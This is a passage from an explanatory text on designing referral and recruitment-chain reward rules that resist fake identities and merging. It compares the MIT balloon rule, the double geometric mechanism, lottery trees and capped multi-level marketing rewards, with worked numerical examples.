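An organiser can also choose payments that make fakes unprofitable. Chen and colleagues do this for the query network described in the last section, with rarity *n* and branching factor *b*. The organiser decides how many levels the question should reach, *h*, and announces all the payments in advance. They work as follows:

- If several people have the answer, the one closest to the organiser wins, and the organiser breaks ties at random.
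- The winner gets a finder's reward and the winner's recruiter gets a referral reward. Everybody else in the winning chain gets $1.
- Both rewards get smaller as the distance from the organiser increases.

Someone who has the answer gains nothing by adding a fake identity. If they posed as their own recruiter, they would collect the referral reward at their level plus the finder's reward one level further down, and the finder's reward at their level already equals that sum. Further fakes don't help, because only one identity can receive the referral reward.

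A recruiter who doesn't have the answer can gain or lose by adding a fake identity. Suppose Ana puts a fake between herself and Ben. If one of Ben's contacts has the answer, Ana and her fake get $1 each, so she gains a dollar. But if Ben has the answer, the fake collects the smaller referral reward for a lower level. The fake also pushes everyone below Ana one level further from the organiser. Somebody in another branch is then more likely to win, and the people at the bottom drop out of the search altogether. Chen and colleagues make the referral rewards fall steeply enough for these losses to outweigh the extra dollars.

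The table applies their formulas to the bushy tree from the last section, in which everybody has three contacts and one person in 1,000 has the answer. The search goes six levels deep and has a 66% chance of success.

| Level of the finder | Chance | Finder | Finder's recruiter | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | $507 | none | $507 |
| 2 | 0.9% | $136 | $371 | $507 |
| 3 | 2.6% | $36 | $100 | $137 |
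| 4 | 7.5% | $10 | $26 | $38 |
| 5 | 19% | $3 | $7 | $13 |
| 6 | 36% | $1 | $2 | $7 |

The average cost is about $17, counting failed searches as $0. But the organiser must have $507 available for a search that will most likely cost $7. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. The payment can grow exponentially with *h* when the first person asked has the answer.

Fixed-payment contracts would achieve the same result for about $6 on average, and Chen and colleagues prove that these contracts are already Sybil-proof under one way of choosing between answers. If Ana puts a fake identity between herself and Ben, the effect is the same as offering Ben less, which she could do without one.

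Direct-referral payments are more useful where fixed payments become very expensive. In the thin tree, a 66% chance of success required a fixed payment of $25,700, or about $17,000 on average, since the organiser pays nothing if the search fails. Direct-referral payments would cost about $174 on average, but could cost as much as $10,600.

In general, the expected cost is of order *h*² whenever *b* is above 1, so it is of order (log *n*)² for a constant chance of success. Split contracts are cheaper, but they aren't Sybil-proof. Direct-referral payments also stay affordable when the organiser wants to come within about 1/*n* of the highest possible chance of success, whereas both other contracts become very expensive.

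On a single line, the expected cost is of order *nh*². An even chance of success requires asking roughly 0.7*n* people, so the cost grows with *n*³, whereas the cost of split contracts grows at most with *n*². Chen and colleagues prove that no Sybil-proof rule can do better on a line if it always finds an answer within the first *h* people and pays at least $1 to everyone in the winning chain.

### When people know too much

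The protection depends on Ana not knowing where the answer is. Suppose she learns that Cara, a contact of Ben's, has it and that nobody closer to the organiser does. If Ana is honest, she earns $1. Each fake identity she adds earns her another dollar, and she doesn't risk losing a referral reward because she knows she won't get one. She can keep adding them until Cara is at level *h* or another answer becomes the closest. The sums are small, but they mean the rule is Sybil-proof only on average, over all the places where the answer might be.

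Chen and colleagues also assume that a cheat attaches all their recruits to one fake identity, and they say their analysis can't handle someone who spreads recruits over several. The organiser also has to know how rare the answer is and the distribution of people's contacts to calculate the payments. MIT knew neither when it opened its website two days before the contest.

### Shrinking the rewards as the chain grows

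In *Sybil-proof Answer Querying Mechanism*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao look for payments that make fake identities unprofitable in every possible chain, whatever people know and whatever others do. Honesty is then a dominant strategy, not just part of a Nash equilibrium.

We can get to one of their solutions by repairing the MIT rule. Each recruiter still gets half as much as the person they recruited, but the finder's reward now depends on the length of the chain. If Dave adds one fake identity, he collects one and a half times the finder's reward for a chain one person longer. He gains nothing as long as each extra person cuts the finder's reward by at least a third. If a finder with no recruiter gets $4,000, a finder in a chain of two can get at most $2,667, and a finder in a chain of three at most $1,778. The same cut protects against Carol's attack, since her payment is always half of Dave's.

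This is one case of what Zhang, Zhang and Zhao call the double geometric mechanism. In a chain of *r* people, the person at position *k*, counting down from the organiser, receives

δ × (1 − α)ᵏ⁻¹ × αʳ⁻ᵏ

δ is the payment to a finder with no recruiter, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Setting α to 1/3 gives the repaired MIT rule. If the person at position *k* adds a fake, the two identities get α and 1 − α times the original payment. The total is unchanged, so adding one fake breaks even and adding more loses money. This is true of each chain separately, so it doesn't matter whether Ana knows that Cara has the answer.

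Setting α to 1/2 pays everyone in the chain the same amount, δ/2ʳ⁻¹. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao prove that this is the cheapest rule that has all the properties they list and never pays a recruiter more than the finder. The table compares these payments with MIT's, with δ set to $4,000.

| People in the chain | MIT rule: finder (total) | α = 1/3: finder (total) | α = 1/2: finder (total) |
|---|---|---|---|
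| 1 | $2,000 ($2,000) | $4,000 ($4,000) | $4,000 ($4,000) |
| 2 | $2,000 ($3,000) | $2,667 ($4,000) | $2,000 ($4,000) |
| 4 | $2,000 ($3,750) | $1,185 ($2,222) | $500 ($2,000) |
| 10 | $2,000 ($3,996) | $104 ($208) | $8 ($78) |

Long chains therefore earn very little. With α at 1/2, a chain of *r* people receives *r*δ/2ʳ⁻¹ in total, or about 2% of δ for a chain of ten. This saves the organiser money, but it pays least for the finders who were hardest to reach, and reaching them is the reason for using a recruitment chain.

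The shrinking reward stops Dave from inventing people, but it can also encourage him to leave out the real people who referred him, a problem the MIT rule had avoided. With α at 1/3, Dave gets $1,185 if he uses Carol's link and $4,000 if he goes straight to the website.

Changing α does not solve this. In *Collusion-proof And Sybil-proof Reward Mechanisms For Query Incentive Networks*, Tang and Zhang (2023) describe a wider family of rules that includes the double geometric mechanism. They prove that if a rule is Sybil-proof and pays everybody in the chain, the finder's reward cannot rise as the chain gets longer. In fact it must fall, because the finder has to earn at least as much without a fake as with one. A finder who adds one fake collects the finder's reward for a longer chain plus a recruiter's payment, which is always more than zero.

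In the models, Dave can't leave Carol out, because he hears the question only from her and the organiser sees who asked whom. On a public website, the organiser can't be sure of either. The falling reward also gives people in a chain a reason to merge, and it is hard to prevent both this and Sybil attacks.

Another Sybil-proof rule suits organisers who want to spread a message or share out a large task on a limited budget. Zheng, Ge and colleagues (2024) prove in *Sybil-Proof Mechanism for Information Propagation with Budgets* that under their rule people do best by contributing their full effort and telling all their contacts, and gain nothing from creating fake identities.

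### Making identities expensive

Sybil-proof payments allow for cheap fakes and make them useless. Identity checks leave the payments alone and make fakes costly or impossible. Under the MIT rule, the first fake is worth half of the finder's reward, so a check removes the temptation only if a fake costs at least that much. For a balloon, this is $1,000. (In schemes where people join by buying a product, the purchase price is itself a cost of each fake.)

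Checking phone numbers falls far short of this. Many websites text a code to confirm that a real person is opening an account, and some businesses will receive these codes for a fee. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports average prices for the year to July 2025 of $0.26 for an American verification, $0.10 for a British one and $4.93 for a Japanese one. At $0.26 each, Dave could profitably add 12 fakes, which would cost him about $3 and bring his total to within a dollar of $4,000. The researchers' attempts to verify fake American Facebook accounts succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% of the time with another. Even at the lower rate, a working fake would cost Dave little more than a dollar.

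Fakes can also be cheaper than the price of a phone number suggests, because one number may serve for several accounts. If a number costs *K* and supports *m* accounts, and each account has other costs of *c*, then an attacker who fills every number pays *K*/*m* + *c* per account instead of *K* + *c*. Using published prices for phone verification, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Identity Amortization* that assuming one number per account overstates the attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. They recommend limiting the number of accounts per phone number. A tight enough limit removes the saving without affecting honest people, who need only one account, whereas raising the price of a number would affect them too. But even a limit of one account per number adds only the price of that number to the cost of a fake, so it wouldn't protect a $2,000 reward.

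Stronger checks try to confirm that each participant is a different person. World ID, for example, uses biometrics to give each person a single credential. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that such systems work only to the extent that people can't sell or share their credentials and automated agents can't generate them. The Kai Noi attacker rented phone numbers from real people for about a dollar each, and someone who stood to gain $1,000 could pay much more to rent a credential.

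These checks also exclude some honest people. According to *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), AI systems can now produce convincing photographs of nonexistent people holding forged government documents. The usual response is to demand stronger biometric proof, such as a test that a live face is in front of the camera. A blind person who relies on a screen reader can't complete such a test without help. An organiser who checks everybody at sign-up would lose some of these people and anyone they might have recruited.

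### How well do checks catch fakes?

Fraud checks can miss fake participants and flag honest ones. In the survey described in *Preventing and detecting fraud in web-based surveys with in-person recruitment*, researchers flagged about 10% of entries as possibly or definitely fraudulent and excluded 6% of all entries. About four in ten of the flagged entries therefore stayed in the sample, and many of these turned out to be legitimate. Withholding payment from everyone flagged would have cheated many honest participants.

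Asking suspicious participants for identification doesn't always show whether they are real. *Potential and Challenges in Collecting Social and Behavioral Data* reports on a survey about teenage drinking in which participants recruited one another online. When the researchers asked for identification, participants generally did not reply or could not provide it. Many who remained under suspicion had new Facebook accounts with no friends or content, which is good evidence of a fake. Failing to send identification is much weaker evidence, particularly for teenagers, who may not have any or may not want to send it to a stranger.

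It is harder still to know how many fakes a check has missed. Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues (2025) note in *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* that researchers detecting fake identities on blockchains, the shared ledgers behind digital currencies, struggle to validate their methods because nobody knows who really owns the accounts. The same difficulty applies to MIT's report that it saw no successful attacks and to the quiet period after the Kai Noi researchers changed their payments.

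For a contest like the balloon hunt, checking identities at the time of payment still looks better than a Sybil-proof rule. Only people in the winning chains need checking, perhaps a few dozen out of more than 4,000, and everyone else can join in seconds without proving anything. The finder's reward also stays at $2,000 however long the chain is, so the offer is easy to explain and nobody gains by avoiding a friend's link. When an organiser makes thousands of small payments, as in a survey, careful checks can cost more than the payments, so a rule that gives people no reason to cheat becomes more attractive.

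Even a perfect identity check would not stop one version of the attack. Before reporting the balloon, Dave could sign up his wife through his link and have her report it. She is a real person with her own social security number, and the couple would collect $3,000 instead of $2,000. The organiser can't distinguish this from a genuine referral, but under the double geometric mechanism the couple would gain nothing.

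## Can one rule prevent both fake identities and merging?

A rule that pays less for longer chains stops people from inventing recruits, but it can also lead them to hide real ones. Nath and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that pays the person at position *k* in a winning chain of *t* people

*R* / 2ᵏ⁺ᵗ

where *R* is the budget. Suppose the family sets *R* at $4,000. If Ana finds the dog herself, she gets a quarter of this, or $1,000. If she recruits Ben and he finds it, she gets an eighth ($500) and he gets a sixteenth ($250).

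Nobody gains from a fake identity under this rule. If Ana finds the dog and credits an invented recruit, her two identities collect $750 instead of $1,000. But if Ben is a real recruit and he finds the dog, he and Ana also collect only $750 together, so they do better by merging. Ben tells Ana where the dog is, she reports it as her own find, and they have $1,000 to divide. If she keeps $625 and gives him $375, each of them gains $125. The family pays $250 more than if they had reported honestly, and doesn't learn that Ben was involved. The incentive to merge grows with the length of the chain, since three honest people would get less than $440 in total.

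### Why the two requirements conflict

Write *x*(*k*, *t*) for the payment to the person at position *k* in a winning chain of *t* people. Nath and colleagues want a rule to meet three conditions, whatever other people do:

- **Sybil-proof:** nobody gains by adding fake identities below themselves. For any number *n* of fakes, *x*(*k*, *t*) is at least *x*(*k*, *t*+*n*) + *x*(*k*+1, *t*+*n*) + … + *x*(*k*+*n*, *t*+*n*).
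- **Merge-proof:** no group of neighbours in the chain gains by posing as one person. For any group of *n* + 1 people, *x*(*k*, *t*) is at most that same sum.
- **Everyone earns something:** each person in the winning chain receives more than zero.

Being Sybil-proof and being merge-proof both depend on how the payment for one identity compares with the total for *n* + 1 identities in its place. If the extra identities are fake, a Sybil-proof rule must pay the single identity at least as much as the group. If they are real, a merge-proof rule must pay it at most as much. The organiser can't tell whether they are fake or real, so a rule with both properties must make the two amounts equal.

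No rule can satisfy this equality and still pay everyone. Suppose Ana recruits Ben, Ben recruits Cara, and Cara finds the dog. Call their payments *a*, *b* and *c*.

1. All three could pose as one person, so a lone finder must get *a* + *b* + *c*.
2. Ana and Ben could pose as one person, with Cara as their recruit. The first person in a chain of two must therefore get *a* + *b*.
3. Ben and Cara could pose as one person recruited by Ana. The second person in a chain of two must therefore get *b* + *c*.
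4. Two people could also pose as one, so a chain of two must get the same total as a lone finder.

Steps 2 and 3 imply that a chain of two people is paid *a* + 2*b* + *c* in total, because Ben's payment counts in both steps. Steps 1 and 4 imply that the total is *a* + *b* + *c*. These totals are equal only if *b* is zero, so Ben gets nothing for recruiting the finder. Nath and colleagues apply the same four equalities to the end of a chain of any length and conclude that the finder's recruiter must go unpaid in every chain of three or more people.

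*Sybil-proof Answer Querying Mechanism* proves that the conflict between preventing fake identities and preventing merging remains even if at most three people can merge. It disappears if only pairs can merge. Under the double geometric mechanism, a person neither gains nor loses by posing as two people, and the same is true of two people who pose as one.

### What remains if some recruiters earn nothing

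Nath and colleagues conclude that if recruiters may get zero, the only scheme that meets the other conditions is a prize paid only to the finder, and the amount must be the same whatever the chain's length. If the prize fell as the chain grew, a finder could profit by letting someone higher up the chain report the dog. If it rose, the finder could profit by adding fake identities. But because this scheme pays recruiters nothing, it gives Ana no reason to tell Ben.

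Their proof misses one case, a chain of two people. The argument about Ben needs at least three, so it doesn't show that Ana must go unpaid there. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao show that a rule can also pay the first person in the chain. For example, the family could pay the first person $1,000 and the finder $3,000. A finder with no recruiter would get both sums. Neither fake identities nor merging would change the total.

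This extra case has little practical use. Ana now has a reason to recruit Ben, but Ben earns nothing by recruiting Cara, so the chain will probably stop with him. And if Ben finds the dog, he would get $4,000 by going straight to the family but only $3,000 by using Ana's link.

### Tolerating fakes but limiting what they earn

Nath and colleagues instead propose a rule that is fully merge-proof but only partly Sybil-proof. The organiser chooses a fraction δ. The finder gets (1 − δ) of the budget, and each recruiter gets δ times what the next person in the chain gets. The MIT rule is the case where δ is one half.

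Merging always loses money under this rule. If Carol and Dave pose as one finder, they collect the finder's reward, which Dave would have received anyway, and give up Carol's payment. Adding fake identities still increases a person's reward, but only up to a limit. Someone who adds *n* fakes multiplies their reward by 1 + δ + δ² + … + δⁿ, which is always less than 1/(1 − δ). The table compares two values of δ for a budget of $4,000. Its last two rows use the condition given earlier for the lost dog and assume that the new recruit tells nobody else.

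| | δ = 0.5 (MIT) | δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finder | $2,000 | $3,600 |
| Finder's recruiter | $1,000 | $360 |
| Next recruiter up | $500 | $36 |
| Limit on the gain from fakes | 100% | 11% |
| Finder's recruiter, if the finder adds one fake | $500 | $36 |
| Recruiting pays if more than this many people are searching | 2 | 10 |
| The same, if every finder adds one fake | 6 | 110 |

A small δ makes cheating less tempting but weakens the reason to recruit. It also increases the share of their payment that recruiters lose when a fake moves them one step further from the finder. With δ at 0.1, Carol loses 90% of her payment if Dave adds one fake, compared with half under the MIT rule. The 11% limit is therefore reassuring only if few people cheat.

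Nath and colleagues acknowledge that people might add as many fakes as they can, however small the gain, but reply that fakes cost something to create, so at some point adding another isn't worth it. If each fake costs $5, Dave would add eight under the MIT rule but only two with δ at 0.1. They also argue that people can't work out the best number in advance, because they don't know what they will earn when they join. This doesn't apply to Dave, who can wait to join until he has seen a balloon.

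### The cheapest rule and the rule for urgent tasks

An organiser who wants to save money might promise the finder at least a share γ of the budget and each recruiter at least δ times what the person they recruited gets. Both promises can hold for chains of every length only if γ is at most 1 − δ. Nath and colleagues prove that paying exactly these minimums is the cheapest way to keep both promises while limiting the gain from fakes to a factor of 1/(1 − δ). This rule is also merge-proof. With γ and δ both at one half it is the MIT rule, which is therefore the cheapest rule that makes those promises, though the theorem does not help the organiser decide what to promise.

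For urgent tasks, Nath and colleagues look for the rule that pays the finder as much as possible while keeping the promise to recruiters. Their answer spends the whole budget on every chain, and the finder gets

*R* × (1 − δ) / (1 − δᵗ)

If δ is one half and the budget is $4,000, a lone finder gets the full $4,000. In a chain of two, the finder gets $2,667 and the recruiter $1,333. In a chain of four, the finder gets $2,133. The rule is still merge-proof, and the limit on the gain from fake identities is unchanged.

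This rule pays out the money that MIT gave to charity, but unlike the MIT rule, it gives the finder a reason to leave out the recruiter. In a chain of two, doing so would earn the finder $1,333 more. Nath and colleagues don't model how fast people join or search. They assume a larger reward for the finder speeds up the task, but a search that depends on recruiting might go faster if recruiters got more of the money.

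### How quickly should the finder's reward shrink?

The rules so far differ mainly in how the finder's reward changes with the length of the chain. Tang and Zhang group many of them into one family, called the Tree Dependent Geometric Mechanism. Each recruiter gets a fixed fraction of what the next person gets, and the organiser chooses a finder's reward for each chain length. Every rule in the family pays everyone in the winning chain and stays within the budget. A rule can also be either Sybil-proof or merge-proof, depending on how quickly the finder's reward shrinks as the chain gets longer.

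Suppose each recruiter gets half as much as the person they recruited. A Sybil-proof rule must divide the finder's reward by at least 1.5 for each extra person in the chain, and so by at least 2.25 for two. A merge-proof rule can divide it by at most 1.75 for two extra people, because three people who merge give up payments of 1, ½ and ¼ times the finder's reward. Since 2.25 is more than 1.75, no schedule of rewards can satisfy both conditions.

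Tang and Zhang's other proposal, the Generalized Contribution Reward Mechanism, is a compromise. It pays the person at position *k*

*R* × αᵗ⁻ᵏ / (1 + α)ᵏ

where α is again a number between 0 and 1. It pays everyone in the chain and stays within the budget, but it is neither Sybil-proof nor merge-proof. Setting α to about 0.37 gives each recruiter half as much as the next person and divides the finder's reward by about 1.37 for each extra person. This is between the MIT rule, which doesn't reduce the finder's reward at all, and the double geometric mechanism, which divides it by 1.5.

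The table uses the formulas to show how much cheating changes the total reward of the people involved when each recruiter gets half as much as the person they recruited.

| Rule | One fake | Two fakes | Two people merge | Three merge | Ten merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT rule | +50% | +75% | −33% | −43% | −50% |
| Compromise | +10% | −6% | −9% | +7% | 8 times as much |
| Double geometric | 0 | −22% | 0 | +29% | 19 times as much |

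Under the compromise, Dave would add only one fake identity. As long as recruiters earn less than the people they recruit, someone who cheats alone can never raise their reward by more than about 24%. Merging is harder to limit because long chains earn so little. In a chain of ten with a budget of $4,000, the finder gets only about $177 under the compromise. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao prove that the gain from merging has no fixed limit under the double geometric mechanism.

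Tang and Zhang say that the compromise outperforms earlier rules in their numerical experiments, which are calculations from the formulas, with no participants. They compare it with Nath and colleagues' rule for urgent tasks when people add fake identities, and with the double geometric mechanism when people merge. The compromise does better in both cases, but each time the other rule has no protection against the kind of cheating being tested. If the two earlier rules were swapped, the compromise would do worse in both comparisons.

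### Which kind of cheating is easier to live with?

Tang and Zhang defend the compromise by arguing that large groups can rarely merge in practice. Merging requires trust, whereas one person can add a fake identity without anyone else's agreement. To merge, Cara has to tell Ben where the dog is, and Ben has to tell Ana, who could then report it and keep all the money.

But some rules pay so much for merging that people might take the risk. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their direct-referral rule, described in the last section, has this weakness. In the bushy tree, a chain of six people gets $7 in total, but the first of them could collect $507 by claiming to have the answer. Chen and colleagues leave finding an efficient Sybil-proof rule without this weakness as an open problem.

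Identity checks can expose fakes but not mergers, because after a merger the person who claims the reward is real and does know where the dog is. An organiser who can check identities before paying should therefore choose a merge-proof rule and use the checks to catch fakes. This is another argument for the MIT rule in a contest like the balloon hunt. Where checks are too expensive, a Sybil-proof rule works best if chains are short and most people in them are strangers.

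### Working together without merging

Some papers use "collusion" to mean merging, and others use it for people who coordinate their actions but keep separate identities. Nath and colleagues note that one study of multi-level marketing considers only people who create fake identities together. The difference matters because protecting against coordination can make a rule Sybil-proof, but protecting against merging conflicts with Sybil-proofness.

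Dave and his wife coordinated in this way when he signed her up and she reported the balloon. Both were real people, but together they gained exactly what Dave would have gained by using one fake identity. Two cooperating people with one identity each can do anything that one person can do with two identities. So a rule that prevents any group from gaining by coordinating also prevents a person from gaining by using fake identities.

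*Prrr* (Chen, Ke and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to a contest on a blockchain. A program on the blockchain needs one report, such as a piece of outside data, to carry out a task, and several people compete to supply it. Each report requires computing work or a financial stake. The system gives every report a random value, and whoever submitted the most valuable one receives the difference between its value and the next highest. If the top two values are 10 and 8, the winner gets 2, and the operator who adds the reports to the blockchain gets 8.

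Each report has the same chance of winning, so people's expected earnings are proportional to the number of reports they produce. Someone with three of ten reports expects three tenths of the authors' total reward, whether the reports carry one name or three. Three people with one report each expect the same total whether or not they pool them. The paper proves that a group of authors can't gain by departing from the protocol together if everyone else follows it, and uses this to show that creating fake identities doesn't increase expected earnings either. This is a Nash equilibrium result, so it is weaker than the guarantee that Nath and colleagues wanted.

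The protocol avoids their impossibility theorem because it pays for reports, and a new name doesn't create a new report. In a recruitment chain, the organiser pays for positions, so a participant can add a paid position by adding a name.

Paying for computing power works in a similar way. Bitcoin miners, who compete to add entries to the blockchain, can expect to earn in proportion to the power they contribute. *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2019) proves that this is the only rule that pays out the full reward, treats miners alike, and prevents miners from gaining either by splitting into several identities or by pooling. Suppose Ana and Ben have one unit of power each and a rival has two. Under the proportional rule, Ana and Ben get half the reward between them whether or not they pool. If the rule paid in proportion to the square of each miner's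 power, they would get a third separately and half together, so they would gain by pooling. With square roots, they would get about 59% separately and half together, so a miner with two units would gain by posing as two people.

Even the proportional rule fails to prevent merging if miners dislike risk and a lottery gives the whole reward to one of them. Two miners who pool their power and share the winnings have the same expected income as before, but it arrives more steadily. Dividing every reward among all the miners removes this reason to pool.

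### Can an organiser pay for credit at all?

Contests with a measurable score can also avoid the conflict. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (Zanolini and Le, 2026) studies public challenges in which people take turns improving a shared solution, such as a faster computer program. If the organiser pays $100 for each point of improvement, someone who raises an exact score by ten points gets $1,000, whether in one step or several and under one name or several. But this doesn't help the family pay Ana, because she didn't find the dog herself, and the only part of her contribution they can see is her place in the chain.

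Zanolini and Le also ask whether a challenge can reward people when a later contributor credits their work, which is closer to a referral payment. The organiser can't tell whether someone is honestly crediting another person or falsely crediting their own second account. They prove that a rule that neither rewards false credit nor penalises honest credit can pay no more for credit than lying costs, so it can pay nothing if lying is free.

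The same reasoning applies to Dave and Carol. Under the MIT rule, Dave loses nothing by crediting Carol, so he can gain her $1,000 by crediting a fake identity instead. The double geometric mechanism removes that gain by making a finder give up part of his own reward when he credits a recruiter. With α at one third and a budget of $4,000, naming one real recruiter costs him $1,333. To pay Carol $1,000 while preventing both fake identities and merging, the organiser has to make lying cost at least $1,000, through identity checks or penalties for fakes and hidden recruiters.

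## What changes when every recruit counts?

Selling a product is an open-ended task, so the organiser can pay for each recruit as they arrive, out of what the recruits spend. A cheat usually has to buy the product again to enter a customer referral scheme under a false name, whereas signing up for the balloon hunt was free. In other open-ended tasks, people contribute work, such as photographs for a map. A fake identity adds no work unless the cheat does it, so false names are less of a risk when the organiser pays for work.

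### A lottery that rewards recruiting

*Lottery Trees* (Douceur and Moscibroda, 2007) proposed a way to persuade people to install and run networked software, which may be of little use until many others run it too. The proposal is a lottery with a single prize, in which each person's chance of winning depends on their own contribution and the contributions of everyone below them in the recruitment tree.

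Zhao, Ma and Ji (2018), in *Generalized Lottery Trees*, set out the formula for the main version, called Pachira. Take the share *c* of all the work that Ana and the people below her have done, and convert it into a weight

π(*c*) = β*c* + (1 − β)*c*¹⁺ᵟ

where β is between 0 and 1 and δ is positive. Ana's chance of winning is the weight of her whole branch minus the weights of the branches that her direct recruits head. The weight grows faster than the share, which is why recruiting helps.

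Suppose β is one half and δ is 1. Ana recruits Ben, Ben recruits Cara, Dev joins directly, and each of the four does a quarter of the work.

| | Branch's share of the work | Weight of the branch | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 75% | 65.6% | 28.1% |
| Ben | 50% | 37.5% | 21.9% |
| Cara | 25% | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| Dev | 25% | 15.6% | 15.6% |

The chances add up to about 81%, and the rest of the time the organiser keeps the prize.

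Ana can't improve her odds with a fake identity. If she divides her work between two names, one above the other, the weight of the lower branch cancels out and her total stays at 28.1%. If she puts the two names side by side, her total can only fall, because two small shares weigh less than one large one. Ana and Ben wouldn't gain by posing as one person either. As in the blockchain contest, protecting against fake identities doesn't conflict with protecting against people posing as one, because the payment is for work.

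However, the incentive to recruit ensures only that Ana prefers a newcomer to join below her rather than elsewhere in the tree. If she is the only participant, she is certain to win, and recruiting Ben to do as much work as she does cuts her chance to 62.5%. If ten people are contributing equally and Ana has no recruits, bringing in an eleventh who does the same amount of work raises her chance from 5.5% to 5.8%. As with the lost dog, recruiting improves her chances only once enough other people are taking part.

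Douceur and Moscibroda list seven desirable properties. Pachira has five of them, and they prove that no lottery tree can have those five and a sixth. One of the two it lacks is a guarantee that the organiser never keeps the prize. To see why, suppose Ana is the only participant and Ben can join through her link or directly. His chance of winning has to be the same either way, or he might have a reason to avoid her link. If one of them always wins, Ana's chance is one minus Ben's, so it is also the same either way and she gains nothing when he uses her link. Her reward for recruiting him therefore has to come out of the organiser's chance of keeping the prize.

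In this example, the organiser would keep the prize about half the time if a thousand equal contributors all joined directly. Zhao and colleagues object that people will stop trusting an organiser who can pay less than the announced budget. They rescale the chances so that the organiser always pays out the whole budget, and say that this preserves the five properties. But by the argument about Ana and Ben, it can't preserve all five if newcomers are free to join directly.

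They also consider dividing the prize among all participants in proportion to their chances of winning. They recommend a single prize for most tasks, because people tend to overvalue small chances of large gains, but recommend sharing when the budget is large or the organiser needs only a few people. They report trial results consistent with this advice, but the trial had only 82 users and 12 tasks in a treasure-hunt app, and budgets and limits on numbers varied between tasks.

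### Why marketing schemes pay by level

Multi-level marketing rewards customers for purchases by the people they recruit and by people further down the referral tree. In *Mechanisms for Multi-Level Marketing*, Emek, Karidi and colleagues (2011) asked which payment rules make sense for such a scheme. They assume that the seller spends at most a fixed fraction of its income on rewards, and that a customer's reward depends only on the people below them in the tree. If it also depended on their own position, customers might delay buying in the hope of being invited into a better one. They also want no upper limit on what a person can earn, even if everyone has a limited number of friends.

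They then add three requirements:

- The rewards from Ana's separate branches add up.
- Her reward depends only on how many buyers there are at each level below her.
- If she has just one direct recruit, that person's reward is enough to determine hers.

The only rules that meet all three are geometric rewards, in which each level is worth a fixed fraction of the level above it, as in the MIT rule.

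The first two requirements mean that every buyer at a given level is worth the same amount to Ana. Suppose a direct recruit is worth $20 and a recruit's recruit $10. The third requirement then fixes the value of the next level. Suppose Ana's only direct recruit is Ben. He earns $60 whether he recruits three people or recruits two who bring in two more between them, so Ana must also earn the same in both cases. In the first, she gets $20 for Ben and $30 for his three recruits, or $50 in total. In the second, she gets $20 for Ben and $20 for his two recruits, so the last two people must be worth $5 each. The same argument gives $2.50 for the next level, and so on.

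### When buying a second copy pays

Geometric rewards can make fake purchases profitable. Suppose a product costs $100 and the seller pays $20 to the buyer's recruiter, $10 to that person's recruiter, $5 to the next and so on, for a total of less than $40 per sale. Ana has 20 friends who will buy the product but won't recruit anyone. If she is honest, she earns $400. If she first buys a second copy under a false name through her own link, and then sends her friends the fake customer's link, the fake account earns $400, which she keeps. She also earns $20 for recruiting the fake customer and $10 for each friend. After paying for the extra copy, she has $520.

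The fake also reduces the reward of the person who recruited Ana, from $220 to $130. *Simple sybil-proof mechanisms for multi-level marketing* (Drucker and Fleischer, 2012) points out this effect, which would also occur under the MIT rule.

One fake gives Ana an extra $20 plus half of her honest reward, so it covers its $100 cost only if that reward is more than $160. Only successful recruiters are therefore tempted to add one. Emek and colleagues prove that the problem goes beyond geometric rewards. If a rule guarantees recruiters some fraction of what their least successful recruit earns, and rewards have no upper limit, somebody will earn enough that this fraction of their reward exceeds the price of the product. That person can then profit by buying another copy and becoming their own recruiter.

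Paying only for direct recruits avoids this. A fake recruit's purchase would earn Ana $20 but cost her $100, and the fake recruit could earn nothing that Ana couldn't earn herself. But then she has no reason to care whether her recruits recruit others.

Emek and colleagues offer two rules that keep rewards for deeper levels of recruits. The simpler one uses geometric rewards but ignores each person's largest branch. If Ana places a fake between herself and all of her recruits, she has only one branch, which doesn't count, so she gains nothing. But an honest customer with only one direct recruit also earns nothing, however many people that recruit brings in. This rule protects only against cheats who keep all of their recruits under one name. The other rule also protects against those who split their recruits among several names. It pays each person the most they could gain by using fakes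 under a basic reward rule, without their having to create any. Emek and colleagues admit that this rule is hard to explain to customers and that it leaves some referrals unrewarded.

### Capping the reward

Drucker and Fleischer's solution is to cap the rewards. Chen and colleagues explain that this works in marketing because people have to buy the product again for every fake identity they create.

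Suppose the product costs $100 and a simple cap prevents any customer from earning more than $100 from referrals. The table shows what Ana has left, after paying for any fake purchase, if she directly recruits friends who recruit nobody else.

| Friends who buy | Honest, no cap | One fake, no cap | Honest, $100 cap | One fake, $100 cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $80 | $40 | $80 | $40 |
| 8 | $160 | $160 | $100 | $100 |
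| 20 | $400 | $520 | $100 | $100 |

With the cap, each extra identity costs $100 and can earn at most $100, so even a very successful recruiter can only break even on it. A higher cap could make fake identities profitable. If the cap were $150 and Ana had 20 friends, she and her fake identity could earn $300 between them, leaving her with $200 after the extra purchase instead of the $150 she would get without the fake.

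Under this kind of cap, a customer can earn at most the price of their own purchase by recruiting. Ana reaches the limit with five direct recruits and has no financial reason to look for a sixth. If the seller instead paid $10 for each direct recruit, she would have a reason to continue until her tenth, but less incentive to send each invitation.

The cap also relies on a second copy being useless to Ana. Emek and colleagues make the same assumption, which they consider valid for information goods. If Ana could resell the copy for $70, a fake would cost her only $30, and the cap would have to drop to $30 to remove the temptation. Generous refunds would cause the same problem.

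Nath and colleagues report that Drucker and Fleischer's rule also protects against groups who create fake identities together, but not against people who merge.

*Fair and Resilient Incentive Tree Mechanisms* (Lv and Moscibroda, 2013) finds a similar trade-off in crowdsourcing where people earn rewards for contributing as well as for recruiting. It proves that no rule can have all the properties the authors want, and offers two families of rules that come close. The first allows unlimited rewards but fails against a strong form of attack in which one participant uses several identities, while the second withstands that attack but limits how much a participant can earn. An organiser who hopes to attract a few exceptional recruiters would prefer the first, and one who expects organised cheating would prefer the second.

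### Sharing the credit fairly

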